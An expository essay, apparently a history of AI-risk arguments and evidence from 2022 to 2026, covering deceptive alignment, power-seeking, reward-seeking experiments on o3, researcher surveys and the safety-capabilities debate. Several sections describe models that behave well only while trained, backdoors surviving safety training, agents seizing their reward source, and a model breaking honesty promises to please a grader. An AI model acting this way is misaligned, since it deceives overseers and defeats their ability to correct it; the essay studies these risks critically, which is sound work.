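A model might also learn good goals, but Ngo and colleagues doubted that these would reliably constrain the bad ones. For example, a model might learn both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If it can search through very many ways of making money, it will probably find some that its version of honesty permits but that a person would consider dishonest.

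### Power-seeking and deceptive alignment

Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that more resources help with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues (2021) developed a mathematical version of this argument. They defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and proved that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move toward high-power situations. The theorem has the same limitation as the "arbitrarily generated" AI in ARCHES, because developers do not choose rewards at random.

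The most important step in this part of the paper is "deceptive alignment", in which a model earns high reward mainly because doing so serves some other goal. Suppose a model has a long-term goal that its developers don't share, and enough situational awareness to recognize that it is in training. High reward makes the developers more likely to trust the model and deploy copies of it. It also protects the goal, because training makes few changes to a model that already scores well. The model therefore behaves well, and the reward reinforces the goal that led it to do so. When the model detects that training is over, it no longer has that reason to behave well.

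A model with the same bad goal but no concern for the future would misbehave at once, and training would correct it. Training could therefore remove short-sighted bad goals and preserve far-sighted ones. There was hardly any direct evidence for this in 2022. Ngo and colleagues relied on analogies, such as politicians who behave better in public than in private, and on the digital organisms that Hendrycks and colleagues had also cited.

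*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a reason to doubt that deceptive alignment would last through training. A deceptively aligned model has to keep checking whether good behavior still serves its hidden plan. During training it always does, so the check never changes the model's behavior and might atrophy. That would leave a model that seeks whatever training selects for.

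Ngo and colleagues sketched two ways an AI could go from seeking power to getting it, the final step in their argument. AI assistants might take on more and more decisions until they effectively controlled large corporations, or an AI might design new weapons and get hold of the facilities to make them. This step has the least support from machine learning and rests mainly on the premise that highly intelligent agents are very effective at achieving their goals. Ngo and colleagues call the outcome an existential threat, but their argument is about humans losing control, and they do not try to show that everyone would die.

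Later versions of the paper added evidence for the earlier steps in its argument. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of the questions about situational awareness that had previously given inconclusive results. It also identified with 100% accuracy which news articles could have been in its pretraining data, a first step toward telling training from deployment. The later versions also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to misbehave after a certain date and found that this behavior often survived safety training in the largest models. Because the researchers trained the models to misbehave deliberately, their experiment shows that deception can be hard to remove, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

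### Carlsmith's six premises

Ngo and colleagues did not estimate how likely their chain of events was. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had done so for a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His report concerns what he called APS systems. These make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science or military strategy. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

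| By 2070: | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
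| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes are enough to do that. With 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% for the first five premises and the sixth unchanged, the total is already just over 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

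One objection to the whole method is what Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so the more steps an argument has, the lower its total probability tends to be. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can reach at most 53% with six steps and 35% with ten, however strong the evidence. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. The fourth premise, for example, assumes a world in which dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and look attractive anyway, and a reader who forgets this will probably give it too low a probability.

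Carlsmith discussed these problems himself. He added that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so he called his total a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument with fewer premises and in a form that concludes that things will be fine. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. His best reply was that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

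The objection gives good reason to distrust the total, but it does not provide a better estimate. The individual premises are more useful because readers can see which ones they disagree with. The argument about training by Ngo and colleagues is most relevant to the third premise, and deceptive alignment is one reason a dangerous system might look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be, since the system would have to care about being deployed and its deception would have to go undetected.

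Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered by one route before 2070, an outcome people might survive. The 5% in the survey that ARCHES cited measures something different.

### Two arguments about reward

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, Cotra described a training method much like the one Ngo and colleagues later assumed. In this method, which she called "human feedback on diverse tasks", a company trains one powerful model on many tasks at once, including software development, novel-writing and games. Cotra argued that because human reviewers make mistakes, a model that exploits those mistakes will earn more reward than one that is always honest. The company then puts many copies of the model to work on research that moves too fast for people to follow. At some point, seizing control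 would bring the model more reward than continuing to cooperate. Seizing control would also help a model that had picked up some other ambitious goal, so Cotra did not need to know which goal training had produced.

Cotra's argument depends on three assumptions: that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, that the method scales far enough to produce AI that transforms science, and that developers rely on ordinary safety measures that correct the misbehavior they see day to day. Because of the third assumption, her argument covers a company that tries to make its system safe in the usual ways and fails, a case the fragility argument in ARCHES did not cover. But her title limits the claim to development "without specific countermeasures," so little follows from it about a company that takes measures against this particular danger.

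*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) began with an ambiguity about what an agent's reward represents. Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to infer whether to maximize the state of the world or whatever number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit all the past data. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the lens. If the reward goes up, the second hypothesis is correct, and the agent has a reason to take control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering.

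This requires quite a lot of the agent:

- It plans over the long term in an unfamiliar environment, and thinks of possible goals at least as well as a person would.
- It investigates rationally when it is uncertain, and the necessary experiments are cheap.
- It has no strong built-in bias toward the goal that its designers intended.
- Its range of possible actions is wide enough to include a successful intervention.
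- If it is advanced enough, it can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares the contest to playing Go against AlphaGo.

This is the only one of the four arguments that explicitly ends in extinction. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. More energy would always make the agent's control of its reward slightly more secure, and people need energy to grow food. Cohen and colleagues also discussed designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people or care only about the near future.

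The conclusion follows fairly well from the assumptions, but a neural network may not satisfy them. The argument assumes an agent that explicitly compares hypotheses about its goal. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and a network can earn a great deal of reward without representing reward at all. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of the boat-racing system that circled for points. This was reward hacking, but the system's policy had no concept of reward. Meinke reserves "reward-seeking" for a model that reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. Such a model can also behave well, for instance by choosing not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably catch it.

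### Testing for reward-seeking

Whether training produces reward-seekers was therefore a separate question from whether it produces cheating. In 2022 nobody had a good way to answer the first question, because models that follow their developers' intentions and models that seek reward do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and misaligned AI.

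Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style the grader preferred in its documents, the model was sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The documents had to give users the opposite preference because a model that read only about the grader's might assume that users shared it, and write in that style to be helpful.

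Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

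In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when its documents said that honesty would be rewarded. Its honesty had come to depend heavily on the grader, which is close to what Cotra and Ngo and colleagues had predicted. Højmark and colleagues also reported evidence from inside a model, which the 2022 arguments lacked. When Anthropic weakened the internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell.

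The finding may not hold for every model. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study for a training course, comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One small replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues limited their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their method also could not distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect another goal, as in deceptive alignment.

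### Why training would select for it

The rule of thumb that training favors whatever correlates with reward now has a precise form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how a trait spreads during training. For a trait that people can recognize from the model's output alone, it reduces to

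Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly a given output shows it, and *ω* is the factor by which one step of training changes that output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait become more likely. If half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and flattery rises from 50% to 55%. This holds whether or not the reward has anything to do with flattery.

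Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, but the reward depended only on the correct answer. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. This is an experimental example of the third item on the 2022 list, a goal that merely accompanies reward, although following hints is a habit that hardly requires planning.

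Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, applied a related framework to several kinds of reinforcement learning. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, as an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, had suggested. For example, working out what the grader rewards helps with both boat races and writing software, unlike a trick that works only in boat races.

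In 2022, Ngo and colleagues expected a wider range of training tasks to remove many accidental correlations, such as the one between keys and reward. If Apollo Research is right, the same variety encourages the model to attend to the grader. Developers who add tasks to prevent one kind of bad goal could then be promoting reward-seeking, which is harder to detect because a competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model that does what its developers intend.

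### From a broken promise to extinction

This evidence mostly supports the third premise of Carlsmith's argument, because it makes it more plausible that systems which look good in testing would behave badly elsewhere. It has little bearing on the fifth premise, since none of these experiments tested whether a model could gain power that people could not take back.

A reward-seeker also need not be ambitious. If it cares only about the score on its current task, it may cheat on that task and do nothing else, and developers keep some influence over it as long as they control the score. Cotra's argument and that of Cohen and colleagues both require a model that looks far enough ahead to prefer seizing the source of its reward over earning the reward. Breaking a promise in order to finish a programming task does not show such foresight. Højmark and colleagues regarded an attempt to seize the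 reward process as the extreme case. They were more immediately worried about settings where oversight is weak or absent and the model has no grader to satisfy.

An AI that had taken control of its reward would not necessarily cause human extinction, because it might leave people alive if they posed no threat and used little that it needed. Cohen and colleagues argued that it would not spare them, because it would always have a use for more energy. Their argument assumes an agent that would accept any amount of harm to people for even a minute increase in the security of its reward. The 2026 experiments did not test for such an agent.

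## 2022: How machine learning researchers responded

The 2022 papers gave machine learning researchers several arguments for existential risk from AI in terms they knew. Nobody who surveyed the field that year appears to have asked about ARCHES or its successors by name. The evidence of how researchers responded therefore concerns the arguments in general, and comes from the minority who agreed to answer questions about them.

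### The 2016 baseline

The survey that ARCHES cited, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), contacted all 1,634 researchers who published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, and their papers had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues called the differences small, but the sample leaned toward junior researchers.

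Respondents also read an essay excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a very capable system with an incomplete objective will often set variables that the objective leaves out to extreme values. About 70% thought this problem was at least moderately important, and 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% considered work on it less valuable at that time than work on other problems in the field, and about 8% considered it more valuable.

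So most of these researchers already accepted that the problem existed but needed a reason to work on it before other things. Providing that reason was closer to the aim of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* than to that of ARCHES.

The survey also showed how much a question's wording affected the forecasts. The 45-year forecast that ARCHES quoted was for machines that outperform people at every task. Other respondents, asked about every occupation instead, gave 122 years, although the two questions are logically similar.

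### Two surveys before ChatGPT

AI Impacts, which helped run the 2016 survey, repeated it in the summer of 2022. It contacted about 4,270 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 5%, the same as in 2016, although nearly half gave at least 10%.

That question offered extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so AI Impacts added two questions that asked about it more directly. It asked some respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. The difference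 may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or the more specific story may have been easier to imagine. Either way, a difference of five percentage points on such questions means little.

The NLP Community Metasurvey, from the same summer, covered natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It drew 480 responses. The main results come from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's leading venues in the previous three years, roughly 5% of everyone who had. About 36% agreed with the statement that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

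Improve the News' *Survey* described these researchers in its headline as people who "fear" such a catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 1% could call it plausible without fearing it much. The statement also doesn't mention extinction. The result is good evidence that a sizable minority of language researchers considered AI catastrophe plausible, but it can't be converted into a probability and compared with the 5% from AI Impacts.

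### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, which is also dangerous. Researchers split fairly evenly on both. Those who rejected the first commonly gave one of these reasons:

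- Developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- People have alignment problems too, so the danger is no worse than the one they already live with.
- Companies would test their systems and catch any faults before release.
- Nobody would design an objective that led to such behavior.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

The last objection may be partly a response to the word "exactly" in the argument. The objection about testing is more substantial, and Ngo and colleagues tried to answer it later that year with the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only during training and so would pass the tests. Researchers mostly responded to the argument about shutdown by saying that designers would choose a suitable objective or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system.

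Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build artificial general intelligence, and those who accepted either argument tended to be among them. But 9 of the 30 who said at some point that it would never be built also gave a date for it in the same conversation, so some of these opinions were not firmly held.

Gates asked 55 people whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question or better incentives. Some of the people who weren't interested wanted to see examples of the risks in existing systems.

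Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large shares for a single conversation, but people were reporting on themselves to the project that had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. "A lasting effect" could also mean anything from a new worry to a clearer idea of why the worry was mistaken. The 15% is more informative because it refers to actions, although nobody checked them.

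### Which readings researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, then tested written and recorded introductions to the subject. In a pilot study they published in December 2022, about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine learning conferences went through eight of them and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

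Five of the eight were by machine learning researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman, Sam Bowman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Steinhardt and Schulman had helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The others were by Gates, Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith. The table gives their approximate order on each question, and those that Gates and Burns grouped together share a number.

| Material | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
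|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, blog posts on how larger models differ in kind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, talk on researchers' views of AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman, essay addressed to language researchers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman, answers to frequent arguments about alignment | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell, the essay excerpted in the 2016 survey | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano, talk on alignment research | 4 | Not placed | 4 |
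| Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Cotra's essay was earlier and shorter than her July 2022 argument about human feedback, and Carlsmith's talk was a version of his six-premise report. Both were popular with people already worried about existential risk. Conference authors complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers.

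Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more technical introductions written by machine learning researchers for their colleagues. That is plausible, but their study cannot separate the effect of a text's style from the effects of its author and message. Steinhardt was a machine learning professor, and Carlsmith was a philosopher. One commenter suggested swapping the authors' names, because readers may find a claim insightful from someone they respect and speculative from a stranger. The same 28 or so people read everything in a set order, so an early text could have affected how they judged a later one, and they probably knew that Gates, whose talk came second, was running the study. With so few readers, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is more reliable than the order in the middle.

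Commenters raised a more serious worry, that the text researchers liked best barely discussed existential risk. One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts made no explicit claim about existential risk and hardly mentioned alignment, and guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Another wrote that researchers seemed to like arguments about AI safety that left out the main concerns, which would mean that they objected to the content and that presenting it differently wouldn't help. Hendrycks had made a similar guess about academics when he and his co-authors left existential risk out of their 2021 paper.

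The best evidence against this explanation is Gates's talk, which came second even though, according to the same commenter, it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. Gates also reported what other machine learning researchers thought and responded to their objections, which may have made the subject easier to accept. Gates and Burns measured approval, which doesn't show whether a text changed anyone's mind. Commenters asked for a test of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, neither of which was among the eight.

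### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubt?

A later experiment, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), did measure changes of mind. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two thirds of respondents were academics, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three of the texts, including Russell's essay again, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk.

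Readers found Russell the most convincing of the four, but no text produced a statistically significant change in opinion. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The result still makes it less likely that a few well-chosen pages would persuade many researchers. A long conversation, as in Gates's interviews, may be more persuasive.

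Field suggested that many skeptics were unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to it. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term usually refers to the argument that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power. (The paper's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the term were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Part of the correlation may come from safety researchers, who tend to know the vocabulary and to worry about the risks. People who already worry also have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

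Researchers readily expressed general concern, with 77% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### Did opinion move?

The three rounds of the AI Impacts survey are the best evidence of how researchers' views changed over time. The third, in late 2023, went to about 20,000 researchers from a wider range of conferences and journals.

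| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | About 14% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | About 70% |

Support for safety research rose substantially between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it. ARCHES and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared in that period, but so did much better language models and much public argument about AI, and the survey can't separate their effects. The question also covered all research aimed at reducing AI's risks, most of which is unrelated to extinction. After ChatGPT, researchers brought their forecasts for machine performance forward by 13 years, but their median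 estimate of the chance of disaster did not change.

The first two samples are fairly comparable because they came from the same two conferences, though not from the same people. The third is less so. A stable median can also hide a wide spread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the direct question about extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. It also reports a mean of about 50% when a similar question was put to the audience of an event on the subject at Harvard, which shows how much the results depend on who takes part.

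Some researchers rejected the survey's premise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. If others who shared his view also declined, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

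A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded from the answers that researchers mostly were not. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name disinformation as the bigger worry.

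*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In Field's earlier survey, 49% of respondents said that people should build artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon" or never. The questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed between the two surveys.

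In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatures show that by 2026 many people inside the companies would support such a request publicly, though not what the employees who did not sign think. That November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still relied on the answers from 2023 for the average researcher's estimate of the danger.

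## 2022 to 2026: Improving safety without improving general capabilities

Safety research can make AI more capable, but at one time few safety researchers seem to have worried about that. *Project Proposal*, an early forum post, described "some amount of consensus" that people working on safety within mainstream machine learning shouldn't think much about it. The best argument was that someone else would probably make the same advance within six months. Its author mostly agreed, but knew of no thorough study of the question and suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers wanted to continue their projects anyway.

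Hendrycks and Mazeika thought safety researchers should worry about improving general capabilities. The central request of "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" is that they measure how much any new method improves both a safety metric and general capabilities. To measure capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested familiar tests such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A good method improves safety more than its gain in capabilities alone would. The most cautious researchers would look for methods that leave capabilities almost unchanged.

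They made this request because greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A model that understands the world better will cause fewer accidents, but it can also do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user. Philosophers have long distinguished intellectual virtues from moral ones, and an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. If a method raises both a safety score and general intelligence, the total risk may go up or down.

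### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated the problem with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. Model B has a better safety score than model A and the same general capabilities, while model C improves on both. The extra capability in model C is a capabilities externality, a side effect that the researcher may not have wanted or measured. Hendrycks and Mazeika said model C's effect on overall safety was less clear than model B's, though they did not call model C bad.

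Readers can't tell from a safety score alone whether a method improved safety in particular or made the model more capable in general, and the score often rises without any safety research. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before developers adapt it to a task, became popular because it made models more accurate. It also made them more robust and better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

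Their real example was anomaly detection. They plotted many image models by ImageNet accuracy and by how well each detected anomalies. The detection score was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image. Random guessing scores 50%. Among ordinary models, detection improved with accuracy, roughly along a line. One method in the plot raised accuracy and detection together along that line, so the model was no safer than its accuracy predicted. Another raised detection well above the line and barely changed accuracy. The line reaches a detection score of only about 88% at 100% accuracy, so if the trend holds, better image recognition alone will not produce a near-perfect detector.

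### An example with invented numbers

Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot suggests a formula for the safety–capabilities balance, though they gave none. As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers test five ordinary models.

| Accuracy of ordinary model | Detection score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 70% |
| 65% | 69% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 80% | 76% |

The straight line that fits these points best is

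Expected detection = 45 + 0.4 × accuracy

so ten more points of accuracy usually come with four more points of detection. Three teams now start from the middle model, with 70% accuracy and 73% detection, and each tries a new method.

| Method | Accuracy | Detection | Gain in detection | Detection expected at that accuracy | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 78% | 5 | 73% | 5 |
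| C | 80% | 78% | 5 | 77% | 1 |
| D | 75% | 82% | 9 | 75% | 7 |

Methods B and C have the same headline result, but an ordinary model as accurate as C would achieve nearly all of C's gain. The remaining point could easily be due to chance, because the ordinary models lie up to two points from the line.

Method D is harder to judge. It adds the most beyond the trend, so it does best on the balance between safety and capabilities. But it also makes the model five points more accurate, so a researcher who wants to avoid externalities would choose B. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended both standards but said little about what to do when the two conflict. They also spoke loosely of a safety–capabilities "ratio", which would be misleading if calculated literally. Method B would have an infinite ratio because its gain in accuracy is zero, and so would a method that improved detection by a hundredth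 of a point without changing accuracy.

### User preferences and truthfulness

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought two popular safety goals resembled model C more than model B. One was learning what users prefer. Companies had used clicks and ratings for years to improve search engines, advertising and translation. RLHF applied the same idea to summaries, answers and computer code. Users prefer smarter models, so a developer who trains a model to please them is partly training it to be smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested teaching models lasting human values instead, such as friendship, knowledge and the competing considerations in ethical theories.

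Critch had also given preference learning a low score, because he expected companies to use it to sell products. The alternative that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed gives companies less commercial incentive, but it isn't a full substitute for preference learning, because a system could understand friendship very well and still misunderstand what the owner of a paperclip factory wants from it.

The other goal was truthfulness, which they divided into three parts. Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world. Calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence, so that when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Honesty means reporting what one believes. Accuracy is a general capability that the whole field already pursues, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

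### Three objections

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. They wanted safety researchers to cooperate with other AI researchers, as security engineers do with other software engineers. Safety researchers would concentrate on rare disasters and the others on AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika then answered three objections.

Some researchers say they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that the rest of the field would supply better models soon enough. Their reply is convincing for someone choosing a next project, but less convincing for someone whose problem appears only in the most advanced models, if companies deploy those models almost as soon as they exist.

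Others worry that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to release products earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought this was a danger for the future, because many companies in 2022 had no safety research team and so were unlikely to inspire false confidence through safety work.

The third objection is that a careful organization has to advance capabilities itself to build powerful AI before less careful rivals do. Hendrycks and Mazeika found it "highly dubious" that anyone could count on keeping a large lead over the whole field. Even with such a lead, they wrote, the organization might reduce risk more by putting the extra resources into safety research.

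Their reply leaves out the strongest version of the argument. A company might accept that it will never be far ahead and still claim that the world is safer if it competes than if it drops out, because it can test the newest models and influence its rivals' habits. Whether that is true depends on how much the company's own progress speeds up its rivals, which Hendrycks and Mazeika did not discuss. Within a few months, people had ChatGPT as a case to argue about.

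### Christiano and Hendrycks on RLHF

In January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that progress on capabilities had let the company make its systems safer, and vice versa. The forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* drew a long exchange between Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and Dan Hendrycks.

Christiano rejected part of Altman's claim. He was most concerned about AI systems that try to cause harm, and he thought their safety should be compared at a given level of ability. Reaching that level sooner doesn't help, he argued, because the weaker systems were never going to kill everyone. But he agreed that much of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more useful, and gave robustness and RLHF as examples. He thought avoiding all such work would be a bad idea, because researchers would give up realistic approaches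 to safety for small delays.

Hendrycks answered that researchers could avoid capabilities externalities without giving up much. He listed adversarial robustness, transparency, trojans, anomaly detection and honesty as topics where research improved safety without improving ordinary accuracy. He agreed that the underlying goal was a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he wanted researchers to aim for minimal externalities as a practical rule. His reason was that people who decide case by case are uncertain, face commercial pressure and can rationalize their choices. Under this rule, method D in the invented example would be suspect even though it gives the best balance.

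Hendrycks's main evidence was ChatGPT. An alignment team at OpenAI had used RLHF to train InstructGPT. He said this work had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into developing general AI.

Christiano did not think Hendrycks's list was as harmless as it looked. Companies hold products back because AI is unreliable and confidently states falsehoods, so anyone who fixes those problems makes AI more valuable. He proposed to judge research by

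safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

where *X* is how much safety progress people should be willing to give up to avoid one unit of acceleration. He thought that a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities was better than one with 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities. By his formula, that is true as long as *X* is below 9.

He also roughly estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and all ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. If powerful AI were ten years away, a 1% speedup would bring it about five weeks closer. He guessed that the same number of extra people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power.

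Much of this disagreement was over what counts as improving capabilities. Hendrycks counted broad, measurable abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction, but not commercial value. He accepted that a safer product is easier to sell, but thought the effect was small and that worrying about it "proves too much", since even talking about existential risk could attract investors to AI. Christiano counted anything that brings powerful AI closer, and by that standard a reliable product that earns money for the next model may matter as much as a better score on ImageNet.

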